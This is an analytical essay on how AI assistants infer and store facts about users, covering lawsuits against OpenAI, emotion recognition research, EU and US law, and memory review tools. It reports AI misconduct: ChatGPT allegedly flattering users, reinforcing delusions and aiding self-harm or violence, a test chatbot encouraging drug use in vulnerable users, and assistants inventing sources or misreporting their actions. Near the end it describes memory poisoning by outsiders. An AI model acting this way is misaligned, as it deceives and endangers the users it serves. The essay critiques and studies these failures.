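On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their allegations that OpenAI built ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and helped some of them plan violence. Iowa's attorney general accused it of "coaching people to commit suicide". Florida had already sued in June, and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September.

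Private suits have increased too. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, counted seven over psychological harm in 2025, and by October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits. According to Fowler, at least a dozen allege that ChatGPT fuelled delusions and contributed to self-harm or suicide.

In reply, OpenAI told the states that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rivals lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards. It also wants any new policies to cover the whole AI industry.

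The allegations cover two different failures. A system may not detect that a user is in distress, or it may keep agreeing with the user despite having all the signs. Better detection helps with the first failure, but the second requires a model that responds differently to those signs. OpenAI's admission about long conversations suggests that this was a real weakness in 2025.

The suits also give OpenAI a reason to prefer false alarms. If its system misses the signs before a user's suicide, the company can end up in court, whereas an adult whose model changed halfway through a conversation usually just complains online or cancels a subscription. Preferring false alarms is defensible when the response is mild, because a missed suicide does more harm than a false alarm. It is a poor guide to drastic responses, because most of the harm from a mistake then falls on the person wrongly flagged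 rather than on the company.

### Safety notes that remain when memory is off

OpenAI says that some safety uses of context continue when memory is off and in temporary chats, and that they are meant for rare, high-risk situations. The company doesn't list these uses, but safety summaries fit the description. Suppose a user writes on Monday that they want to kill a former boss, and on Tuesday, in a new chat, asks how to find somebody's home address. The second request looks ordinary without some context from Monday's chat.

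A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time, without saying how long, and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern. In its tests across several conversations, the summaries and related training improved the rate of safe responses by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. In everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

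The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. That average could reflect trivial slips in nearly all of them, or serious errors in about one in six and none in the rest. The difference matters because a serious error could turn a crime novelist's research into a note about violent intentions.

One argument for letting users see these notes is that they could correct such mistakes. Only the user knows whether Monday's message was a threat, a joke or a line of dialogue, and someone who gets evasive answers for weeks without knowing why can't correct the cause. People who suspect that ChatGPT keeps hidden notes on their state of mind may stop confiding in it when they most need help. Most people also assume that nothing carries over once they switch memory off.

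There are serious arguments against letting users read and delete the note. A person planning an attack could learn which phrases produced it and word the next request differently. If they could delete the note, they could do so before asking. Someone in a suicidal crisis might find it painful to read a description of themselves as suicidal, and might erase the one thing that would make the system more careful in the next conversation. A short-lived note used only in emergencies also does less damage than a permanent one.

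These objections are strongest against immediate erasure. They are weaker against letting users contest a note, because a trained reviewer could hear the novelist's explanation without revealing the exact wording or the rule that triggered it. OpenAI already uses human reviewers for its alerts. Whether users should see the note is the hardest question, and the answer may depend on the risk. Once the immediate danger has passed, a user flagged for self-harm could be told gently that an earlier conversation is making ChatGPT more careful. The argument for withholding the details is stronger for suspected violence.

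OpenAI could at least tell both groups how long the notes last. That would not help anyone evade detection unless the period were so short that an attacker could wait it out.

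## Emotion read from voice and face, and the European rules on inference

OpenAI guesses age and distress mainly from what people type and when they type it. A system with a microphone or camera can also use tone of voice, facial movements and gaze. European law is stricter about these bodily signals than about text, partly because lawmakers doubted that the signals reveal what people feel.

### A voice assistant and a car

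Google's Live API lets developers build voice assistants on its Gemini models. The *Live API capabilities guide* describes an option, affective dialog, that developers can switch on to make Gemini adapt its style of response to the user's expression and tone. Someone who says "fine, carry on" through gritted teeth could then get a gentler reply than someone who says it cheerfully. The guide describes no message reporting the inferred mood to the developer or the user. Developers can request a transcript, but it would contain the words and not the tone that changed the reply.

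With a second option, proactive audio, Gemini can stay silent when what it hears isn't relevant. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* gives an example in which two people chat near an assistant instructed to speak only about Italian cooking. The assistant ignores a remark about French cuisine, but offers a recipe when one of them mentions liking Italian food and asks, "do you know how to make a pizza?" It identified the topic correctly, but the question may have been meant for the other person. The topic is only a rough guide to whether anyone is talking to the assistant. The assistant also has to listen to everybody in the room, including people who never chose to use it.

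Google's current guide covers both options for Gemini 3.8 Live. An earlier version listed them as available in Gemini 2.5 Flash Live but not in the newer 3.1 Flash Live, so a voice product could gain or lose sensitivity to tone when its developer changed models.

Driver monitoring is narrower. A camera near the steering wheel tracks the driver's head and eyes, software infers whether the driver is paying attention to the road, and the car sounds a warning if they aren't. Since July 2026, EU vehicle-safety law has required a distraction warning in all new cars. Above 50 km/h, the car must warn a driver who has been looking down for 3.5 seconds, for example at a phone in their lap. At lower speeds, the limit is six seconds.

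Gaze is excellent evidence that a driver can't see the road, but weaker evidence of attention. Someone can look straight ahead while thinking about something else, and the camera will detect nothing wrong. The same law requires these systems to delete the data immediately after processing and forbids giving it to third parties. A mistaken warning therefore annoys the driver for a moment but leaves no record that they are easily distracted.

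### What a face reveals

Inferring emotion is harder than inferring where somebody is looking. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for what they call the common view, for example that a scowl means anger and a smile means happiness. They judged this view by three standards. An expression is reliable if people usually make it when they feel the emotion. It is specific if they rarely make it otherwise. It generalises if both hold across situations and cultures.

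Reliability was weak in one analysis of 47 studies, which covered six emotions and 3,599 participants. The expected facial movements appeared in only 19% of emotional episodes on average. Where researchers measured intensity, the correlation between facial movements and emotion was 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most studies didn't report how often people made the same faces without feeling the emotion, so specificity is largely unknown.

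A system that infers emotion from the face can miss anger or report it when there is none. Suppose a person is angry in 50 of 1,000 moments on camera. They scowl in 20% of the angry moments and in 5% of the others, perhaps because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes. That gives 10 angry scowls and about 48 other scowls. A system that labels every scowl as anger would be right for 17% of the scowls, and it would miss 40 of the 50 angry moments.

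The review cites a study of 55 judo fighters who had just won. Only eight produced the smile that psychologists associate with real happiness, and all eight were interacting with somebody at the time. The review also reports that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret the wide-eyed gasp, supposedly the face of fear, as a threat.

Barrett and colleagues report that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, and that facial movements carry social information that depends heavily on context. Many scientists are more sympathetic to the common view. In a 2014 survey that the review cites, 80% of the 149 emotion researchers who replied thought there was compelling evidence for universal signals of some emotions in the face or voice. But even a universal tendency can be too weak for a computer to infer how a particular person feels at a given moment.

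### Newer models, and what their scores measure

The review predates models that interpret images, sound and words together, and these have improved on some tests. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open-weight models on 2,500 portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. Agreement between two experts was only 0.20 across all 40 emotions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.47 on the five they agreed about most.

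When the researchers asked the models to write out ratings for those five, the average agreement with an expert was 0.43. When they asked whether each face expressed a given emotion and used the probability the model assigned to "yes", average agreement rose to 0.55. With the second method, all 11 models agreed with an expert better than a second expert did. Earlier claims that such models can't do this were partly a result of how researchers had asked.

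An AI image generator made the portraits, so there were no real feelings to detect. The models had learned to predict what an observer would say about a face. That could be enough for an assistant that only needs to respond to how someone comes across, as a colleague would, but not for one that saves "is angry" as a fact about the user.

Acting causes a similar problem. Licht (2025), in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, asked models to rate how emotionally intense speakers were on video. When actors performed set sentences, the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with the average human rating. For speeches from the Canadian House of Commons, the best reached 0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the human ratings. Human raters agreed well on the parliamentary videos, so the task was possible. Masking the background and cleaning up the sound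 didn't consistently help. Most voice assistants will process speech that is closer to the parliamentary speeches than to the actors' performances.

In the same data, people who read the transcripts and people who watched the videos gave similar ratings of whether a speech was positive or negative (a correlation of 0.71), but their ratings of its intensity were nearly unrelated (0.12). Voices and faces therefore carry information that text loses. An assistant that could use it well might notice that a calmly worded message came from someone close to tears.

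Human performance is a low standard for some of these tasks. In *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2026), people identified the emotion in a recorded voice 45% of the time, and the best of three older Gemini models did so 47% of the time. With gestures, that model identified positive emotions more often than people did (85% to 76%) but negative ones less often (59% to 77%). A system with that bias would be most likely to misread the people who need a gentler reply. On *MME-Emotion*, a broader benchmark, the best model tested by Zhang et al. (2026) scored 39.3% on recognising emotions.

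### Whose emotions the systems miss

Accuracy also varies by language, though not always in the same direction. Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, tested speech models on television dialogue in English, German and Japanese. The table shows scores out of 100 when the models received only the sound:

| Model | English | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 49.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |
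| Kimi-Audio 7B | 57.9 | 39.0 | 23.9 |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | 42.0 | 45.7 | 46.6 |

Kimi-Audio's score fell by more than half from English to Japanese, while Voxtral did best in Japanese. The emotion labels came from the original English dialogue, so some of the apparent error in Japanese could come from actors delivering lines differently. Adding a transcript usually improved accuracy, but it widened the gap between men and women in some models and narrowed it in others.

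Several systems also seem to underestimate men's emotions. In both of Licht's datasets, four of the five models he reports in detail overstated women's emotional intensity relative to men's, compared with human ratings. The differences were at most eight points on a 100-point scale. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) reports a comparable pattern in English text for word lists, conventional classifiers and language models.

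The evidence conflicts on whether software reads faces equally accurately across groups. *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance* found that face-reading software developed in the West was more accurate on Western faces than on Eastern ones. In a later test, summarised in EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?*, GPT-4o reached 86% on a standard set of photographs, and its accuracy did not differ by the actor's race or sex. But the faces were again posed, and equal accuracy on posed faces doesn't guarantee equal accuracy on spontaneous expressions across cultures. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* notes that Western observers commonly associate a broad smile with competence, while Eastern observers may associate it with naivety.

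### What the AI Act counts as emotion recognition

The preamble to the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as reasons for concern about emotion recognition. Barrett and colleagues applied the same three standards. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. It defines biometric data as personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or voice.

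The Act bans using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets the ban. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, a law firm's summary, the banned uses include a call centre tracking its employees' anger and a school using emotion recognition in admissions tests. The exceptions are narrow, and the Commission doesn't accept general monitoring of staff for stress as a safety measure.

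Emotion that a system infers from written text falls outside the ban, as CMS also reports, because the words of a message aren't biometric data. Freshfields, another law firm, adds that keystroke patterns do count, while fatigue and pain don't count as emotions. Small differences in what a system measures therefore decide which rules apply:

| System | Signal | Result under the Commission's interpretation |
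|---|---|---|
| Call-centre software that scores employees' anger | Voice | Banned |
| The same software scoring customers' anger | Voice | Allowed, but customers must be told |
| Chatbot that infers anxiety from a message | Words | Outside the definition |
| Chatbot that infers anxiety from typing rhythm | Keystrokes | Banned at work and in education, notice required elsewhere |
| Car that detects a sleepy driver | Eyes and face | Outside the definition |

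Attention is hard to classify because it is neither an emotion nor an intention. The Commission allows software that tracks students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, but treats using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention as banned.

It is also unclear whether affective dialog meets the definition. Google Cloud says the model attempts to understand the user's tone and emotional expressions, which suggests that it does. A developer could argue that the purpose is a pleasant conversation and that the system never produces an emotion label, but this seems weak because the definition doesn't require a label and the option has no use unless the model responds to emotion. If the definition applies, an employer who gave staff a voice assistant with the option switched on would risk breaking the ban.

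### Is text a sensible place to draw the line?

The rules on emotion recognition don't apply when a chatbot infers anxiety from typed text, such as the message from the user who couldn't sleep because the rent was due. They would apply if that user said the same words aloud and the system used the strain in their voice, although the guess and the saved note could be identical.

There are reasons to treat emotion read from voice and face differently from emotion read from text. People choose their words but have less control over their voices and faces, and a camera can collect data from someone who never used the product. Bodily signals are also less reliable than words. Licht found that models were better at judging whether a speech was positive or negative from the text than from the video.

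That last reason holds only if the worry is about mistakes. Accurate guesses, such as when a user is easiest to nudge, can also do harm, and they are more likely to come from text. If the worry is that a system could use its guesses to influence someone, a definition based on biometric data leaves out text, which most assistants rely on.

The exemption may also not hold up in court, because the wording of the ban mentions neither biometric data nor intentions. The Commission reads both into the ban from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, but its guidelines are not legally binding, according to an official cited by ThePrint. A court could read the ban literally, and an employer who used a language model to score the mood of staff emails would then be breaking it.

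### Bans that apply to text as well

Two other bans don't depend on biometric data. The first covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The second covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. They apply even if the company didn't intend the harm.

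A late-night message that gets somebody to book a swimming lane doesn't come close to this. One that gets them to take out a loan they can't repay might, especially if the system had learned that they were short of money. The laboratory chatbot that encouraged drug use in the 2% of users who were gullible or over-reliant is a harder case, because it clearly exploited a weakness but gullibility isn't on the list. A regulator would probably have to argue that the encouragement was itself manipulative. Proving that requires evidence of how the system treated different users, which an outsider would struggle to get.

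### Which duties apply in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates to 8 July, postponed part of the AI Act. It took effect on 27 July, just before many of the original deadlines. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that the main transparency duties still apply from 2 August 2026. The new dates for high-risk systems appear in a notice by Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies. For inferences about users, the position is:

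| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to make clear that a person is dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone emotion recognition systems | 2 December 2027 |
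| High-risk duties for AI embedded in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

More rules took effect on 2 December 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists new prohibitions concerning explicit deepfakes and a duty on older systems to mark the synthetic content they generate. Neither restricts what systems may infer about users.

The postponement matters because the high-risk duties include managing risks, keeping logs and achieving an appropriate level of accuracy. Until December 2027, a shop can use software that infers emotions from customers' faces without the AI Act requiring anyone to show that it works. The shop must tell customers that the system is operating, but doesn't have to tell them what it inferred.

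### Rights over a guess

The GDPR fills some of these gaps because it covers every kind of personal data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system the AI Act does not ban may still be unlawful under the GDPR. A separate Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR, but it was still going through the legislative process in July 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

An inference can be personal data even if it is only an opinion. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his script. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data about him. The reasoning extends to a chatbot's saved note that a user is anxious. The user can ask for a copy, as the people who donated their ChatGPT data did.

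Some inferences get stronger protection. OT (C-184/20), decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the head of a publicly funded body to declare their interests, including their partner's name, for publication online. The court held that the rules for sensitive data applied because a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name. Those rules generally forbid processing without a specific justification, such as explicit consent.

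This broad interpretation covers much of what people tell an assistant. A user who mentions her wife while asking about train times has disclosed her orientation, and over a year most people's chats will suggest something about their health, religion or politics. Critics can fairly object that it makes almost all data sensitive, since someone could deduce a sensitive fact from almost anything. But it suits language models better than paper files, because the models make such deductions easily and at scale. The GDPR's list of sensitive data doesn't include emotion itself, so a note that a user seemed sad on Tuesday may not qualify, although a note that she has depression is health data.

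The other rights have conditions. People can demand erasure when, for example, the company no longer needs the data, and it probably does not need a guess about last month's mood. They can object to profiling if the company's legal basis is its own legitimate interests, and it must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. They cannot object on this ground if the legal basis is a contract with the user, so a provider can defend its profiling by arguing that memory is part of the service they signed up for. If they object to direct marketing, the company must always stop using their data for it.

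The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A credit refusal qualifies, but a shorter list of restaurants almost certainly doesn't. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In 2025 it ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract costing about €10 a month. It held that the company that assessed her credit must explain in understandable terms how it used her data, and suggested that the company could say how different data would have changed the result. Users of assistants would benefit from the same explanation, but most adaptations are too minor to entitle them to it.

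### Correcting a guess that is neither true nor false

The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. A user can disprove a label such as "low income" with a payslip, but it is less clear what would disprove "anxious", "difficult to please" or "responds better after 10 PM".

In Nowak's case, the court said that a candidate can't use the right to have personal data corrected to change wrong answers after an exam, because the mistakes accurately show what he knew that day. But the data would be inaccurate if someone had mixed up two candidates' scripts, or if the examiner's comments didn't properly record the assessment. By that reasoning, a provider could refuse to change the label "anxious" by arguing that it correctly records what the model inferred.

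However, the court also tied accuracy to the purpose of the data, which favours the user. An examiner's comment is meant to record a judgement made on one occasion, but a memory is stored so that later answers will suit the person. If the user isn't anxious, a note saying they are doesn't serve that purpose, even if it faithfully records the system's guess. The GDPR also requires companies to keep data up to date where necessary, so a note about the user's mood that was accurate in March can be inaccurate by April.

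The record "Inferred anxiety on 3 March from a message about rent" is clearer and more honest than "is anxious", but it is harder to correct, because the system did make that inference, even if it was wrong. Someone who disputes the record would do better to ask the provider to erase it or stop using it.

A score can also be accurate for a group but misleading about one user. Suppose an age classifier gives a 40-year-old a score of 0.62 for being under 18. If the classifier is well calibrated, 62 of every 100 people with similar signals are under 18, and this user's real age doesn't make that false. The user's complaint is that the product applied a fact about the group to them. Replacing the score with their real age fixes this, which is why OpenAI's system stops guessing a user's age once they prove it.

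No document can settle a question about feelings in the same way. Users can be wrong about their own feelings, but they usually have much better evidence than a system that heard one sentence, and accepting their word does little harm when the guess only affects the tone of a reply. Where both accounts matter, the GDPR lets people complete a record with their own statement, so "sounded angry" could appear beside "was talking over a drill".

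### A right to reasonable inferences

If it is hard to establish whether a guess is true, the law could instead examine how a company made it. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed this in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argue that European law protects the data people provide much better than the conclusions companies draw from it. They cite a 2014 case in which the Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not personal data, and the limits on correction in *Nowak*.

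The proposed right would cover high-risk inferences, those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the source data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and whether the data and method are statistically reliable. The person could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

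Inferring a job applicant's honesty from their face would fail the proposal's reliability test, given the evidence that Barrett and colleagues reviewed. The 10 PM note might pass that test but fail the purpose test, because finding the hour when someone stops arguing is a poor reason to study them. The proposal can therefore address inferences that are harmful because they are accurate, which a right to correction can't.

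Regulators could achieve part of what a specific right would by enforcing the GDPR's existing requirements of fairness, accuracy and a legitimate purpose, and some object to a specific right for that reason. But those requirements leave the affected person with little to invoke, whereas a specific right would put the burden of justification on the company. Companies also object that explaining their methods would expose trade secrets, but they could disclose error rates and the kinds of data they use without publishing a model.

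The proposal suits lenders better than assistants. A lender draws a few important inferences about each applicant, while a chatbot may make dozens of small guesses in a conversation, and nobody could justify each one in advance. Limiting the right to important decisions avoids this problem but leaves out harm that builds up slowly, such as a year of suggestions for slightly cheaper products. A workable version might require providers to justify types of inference, such as income or emotional state, before storing them.

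### The contrast with US states

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so people's rights depend largely on where they live. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting voiceprints or scans of face geometry, and lets individuals sue companies that don't. The Illinois law is mainly about identifying people, so it might not cover a system that measured tone without creating a voiceprint.

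California deals with inferences more directly. Under its privacy law, personal information includes the inferences a business draws to build a profile of someone, including their psychological trends and attitudes, whether those inferences come from a voice or from typed words. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that residents can ask to see inferences a business generated itself, although the business needn't reveal trade secrets. But the law covers only businesses that are above a certain size or trade heavily in data, and it generally lets them draw an inference first and leaves the resident to ask about it, whereas the GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis before drawing one.

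## What the user would need to be able to review

A Californian who asks a company for its inferences may get back a list of labels. The list needn't explain where each label came from or which answers it changed, and users of AI assistants have the same problem. What they can see depends mostly on where the system holds its guess:

| Case | What the system inferred | Where it held the guess | What the guess changed | What the user could see |
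|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memory | Goals, preferences, some feelings and health problems | Saved notes and a background description | Later answers and web searches | A summary, and some of the sources behind a response |
| Muse | Unspoken goals, and which prompts work | Files on the user's virtual machine | Timing and wording of suggestions | The files, if the user knows they exist |
| Experiments with profiles | For example, that a harmful request had an innocent purpose | Text placed before the question | Agreement, accuracy and refusals | In ordinary use, one answer with nothing to compare it with |
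| Training on approval | Which simulated users would reward encouragement, or what users in general approve of | The model's weights | Encouragement of harm for a few, or flattery for everyone | Only the answers |
| TalkTuner dashboard | Age, gender, education, socioeconomic status | Activity inside the network | Recommendations, such as flights | Each guess and its confidence, in a prototype |
| Age and distress detection | Being under 18, or in danger | Classifier scores and safety summaries | Content limits, choice of model, alerts | An age category, but little about distress |
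| Emotion from voice and face | Mood or attention | Processed sound or images, sometimes with no stored record | Tone of a reply, or a warning | At most a notice that the system is operating |

Reading the stored text wouldn't have revealed most of the harm in these cases. A keen hiker who finds "likes hiking" in a memory list has no reason to delete it, and can't tell that it might lead the system to answer a dangerous question about fire. Users therefore need to be able to review how an entry arose and what effect it had, as well as its wording.

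### What a full record would contain

In the earlier example, a message about rent led to a note that the user had a low income, and the note later shortened a list of restaurants. With invented details, a full record of that note might look like this:

| What review must show | Entry | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| The stored statement | "Low income" | The user earns well |
| Whether the user stated it | No, inferred | The user never said it |
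| Source, author and date | "The rent is due again", 3 March; written by the background process | One complaint is poor evidence, or it is out of date |
| How sure the system is | 40% of guesses like this are right | The product relied on a weak guess |
| Where the product may use it | Shopping, travel, restaurants | It has no place in a birthday dinner |
| Responses it affected | Restaurant list, 10 March | The user got a worse list without knowing |
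| Who else received it | A restaurant search service, 10 March | The guess left the product |

The confidence figure is useful only if it comes from testing, because a model asked how sure it is will generate more text. A provider could instead show how often the model gets each type of fact right, which Wang and colleagues found varies widely. Users would then know which entries to check first.

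The hardest part to fill in is which responses an entry affected. A log can show that the product placed the note in the context window on 10 March, but not whether the list would have been different without it.

A provider could also fill in most of this record for a classifier's score. Probes could supply rough entries for guesses inside the network, but the record would not cover habits learned in training.

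### What four products show

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes Memory summary, a page recently added to Gemini where users can view, edit and delete what the assistant understands about them. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* is the equivalent guide for Claude. The table compares both with OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT and, for Muse, Meta's launch post and TIME's account of the files. "Not described" means only that these documents don't mention the feature.

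| What review must show | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored statement | Summary that may omit details | Editable summary | List of topics that users can open and edit | Files that users can browse |
| Stated or inferred | Not described | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Source and date | Sources for some responses, not for each line of the summary | Not described | Links to past chats that Claude cites, not for each topic | Session logs, but no source for each entry |
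| Confidence | Not described | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Where it may be used | Optional project-only memory | General purposes | Separate memory for each project | Not described |
| Responses affected | Sources, possibly incomplete | Not described | Citations of past chats and visible searches | A log of actions, not of the memories behind them |
| Other recipients | General policy | General policy, including human reviewers | General policy, including workplace exports | General policy |

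Claude's page most directly shows what the product has stored, since Anthropic says the list includes everything Claude remembers. But on paid plans Claude can also search past chats, so the list doesn't cover everything that can affect an answer. ChatGPT does the most to connect memory to a particular response, and Muse gives users access to the most material.

Gemini's summary of what it knows about a user is easy to correct, but the feature works only in English. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) describes telling Gemini about two cats in Afrikaans and finding the fact in English in the summary. A user who reads no English would struggle to check the summary.

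The most serious gap is the lack of a label for inferences. A provider could easily add one when the system writes the note, and could estimate the label for older notes, as Dash and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

A user could approve every item in a complete list of memories and still miss other information that shapes the answers they get. Meta tells users of Meta AI, its general chatbot, that it also personalises replies using their age, their gender, and interests based on the content and adverts they view.

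### Asking the assistant, or testing it

Asking an assistant what it remembers can be an unreliable way to review its memory. When Joshi asked ChatGPT what it knew about their personal life, the answer only partly matched the list of saved memories. Ellis also got inconsistent results from asking Gemini. Google now lets users open the Memory summary by typing "What do you know about me?", which is better because the answer comes from the stored summary.

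Otherwise, a model can report only what the product has given it for that question. If retrieval finds the notes about diet but misses the one about income, the model will leave out income. It can also invent a source, as Muse did with Aten. In *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, the Future of Privacy Forum warns that a chatbot may wrongly report that it has carried out a user's request about their data.

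A stored entry doesn't prove that the model uses it. Joshi repeatedly told ChatGPT to ask reflective questions one at a time. ChatGPT saved several versions of this preference but didn't reliably follow it.

A comparison of answers with and without one entry gives much better evidence. The provider could run the birthday request 20 times with the low-income note and 20 times without it, keeping everything else the same. If 14 of the first 20 lists contain only cheap places, and 5 of the second 20 do, the estimated effect of the note is

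14/20 − 5/20 = 45 percentage points

With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 17 to 73 points, but the note clearly matters. A single pair of answers would be much weaker evidence. If half of all lists were cheap regardless of what the memory contained, about one pair in four would still have a cheap list with the note and a more expensive one without it, just by chance.

The obstacle is the number of runs required. Testing each of 200 notes on this one question would take 20 runs with the full memory and 20 more for each note removed, or 4,020 in total. If the product had retrieved only five notes for the answer, testing those would take 120 runs.

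Removing one note at a time can also miss an effect. If another note records that the user shops at discount stores, the model may infer a tight budget from either note, so deleting only one would change nothing. Testing all ten pairs of the five retrieved notes would add 200 runs, 20 for each pair. For an agent, the provider would also have to simulate the actions, so that testing why the agent wrote an email doesn't send 20 copies of it.

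Users can already check roughly whether memory changes an answer. In ChatGPT, they can ask the same question in an ordinary chat and in a temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized". In Claude, they can ask it with memory on and again with memory paused. Both methods exclude the whole memory, so users can learn that something in it affects the answer, but not which entry.

Ellis tested the removal of a single entry by telling Gemini to remove the two cats from its summary. Gemini could then no longer give the number of cats, but it could still report that the summary had been changed and that the change concerned cats. Ellis tested only recall, not whether the information about the cats still affected other answers.

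An "answer again without this" button beside each source would be a reasonable compromise. Each use would require generating one extra response, and users would need a warning that answers vary even when the sources stay the same. The provider could run the larger comparisons on a sample of questions and publish the results for each type of entry.

### Entries planted by outsiders

Microsoft reported in February 2026 that companies were trying to plant entries in assistants' memories so that the assistants would favour them in later recommendations. It called this "AI Recommendation Poisoning". OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software vulnerabilities, lists memory poisoning among its top ten for AI agents, according to Cross (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Profiles Users and Non-Users Hourly*.

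Planted entries show why users would need to see where each entry came from, since little else exposes them. A user who finds the note "Prefers Northfield for travel insurance" can't tell from the wording whether they said so and forgot, the assistant inferred it, or an outsider planted it. But almost anyone would be suspicious if the note were marked "written on 4 April while reading a web page".

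For this to work, software outside the model has to record the source, because a model that an outsider has misled could record a false one. The source also has to stay attached when a note is rewritten. If a background process combines the insurance note with the user's remarks about a trip, the new sentence should keep both sources. Otherwise the outsider's claim will seem as credible as the user's words.

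ChatGPT's Sources can include a connected email that contributed to a response, so users might be able to spot some planted entries after they have had an effect. None of the four companies describes a way to list every memory that came from something the user didn't write. Such a list might let a user check a dozen entries instead of 200.

### Do people open and use these pages?

There is little evidence on whether people use or understand such controls. The four companies' descriptions of their memory controls give no figures for how many people open the page, understand it or correct anything. The students who tried TalkTuner used its controls, but the researchers had put the display in front of them, so they didn't have to find it in a settings menu.

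Some users care a great deal about saved memories. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user describes using saved notes as "a lightweight configuration layer" and says they are a big part of why they chose ChatGPT over its rivals. But people who post about memory settings are hardly typical users.

Even specialists can find the controls hard to understand. In 2025, Joshi, who works on AI governance, couldn't tell whether to state a preference in a chat or edit the settings, and concluded that neither was enough. The pages have improved since then, but the difference between a summary, a saved memory and a past chat is just as hard to guess.

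People may also dislike what they find. Willison quotes Mikhail Parakhin on an early memory feature in Microsoft's Bing. The team first planned to let users see and edit their profiles, but hid the profiles after learning that "people are ridiculously sensitive". In Parakhin's example, a user read "Has narcissistic tendencies" and replied, "No I do not!"

That reply was the kind of correction a review page is for. Stopping the system from making amateur diagnoses would have been better than hiding them. The anecdote doesn't include how many users complained or whether others found their profiles useful.

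In a proper study, researchers would ask consenting users to check a system's memory containing a few known errors, then measure how many errors they found and whether they could predict what each control would do. Researchers would also count how many people opened the memory page without being reminded. If 5% did so in a month and found half the errors in what the system had stored about them, review would catch 2.5% of all errors that month, assuming errors were equally common across users.

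### How much of the work should fall on users?

A safeguard that catches 2.5% of errors can't be the main one. Reviewing 200 notes at ten seconds each would take a user 33 minutes, and they would have to start again when the system rewrote the notes. The company can also use a review page as an excuse, by treating any mistake the user didn't correct as one they accepted.

Joshi argues that users should have control because they are the experts on their own lives. That seems right for questions an auditor couldn't answer, such as whether someone is anxious about rent or wants a health problem mentioned at work. Joshi also wants users to be able to restrict health memories to health questions, so that they don't have to check every later email for mentions of a diagnosis. But Joshi thinks user control also needs other safeguards and outside oversight.

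Users can't compare the answers they get with the answers other people get. In the laboratory study of training on approval, users who got good advice would have had no sign that the chatbot was harming a few others. An auditor could detect this harm by using test accounts that differed only in how dependent the user seemed. Auditors could also compare answers with and without an entry when doing so would be too expensive for one person.

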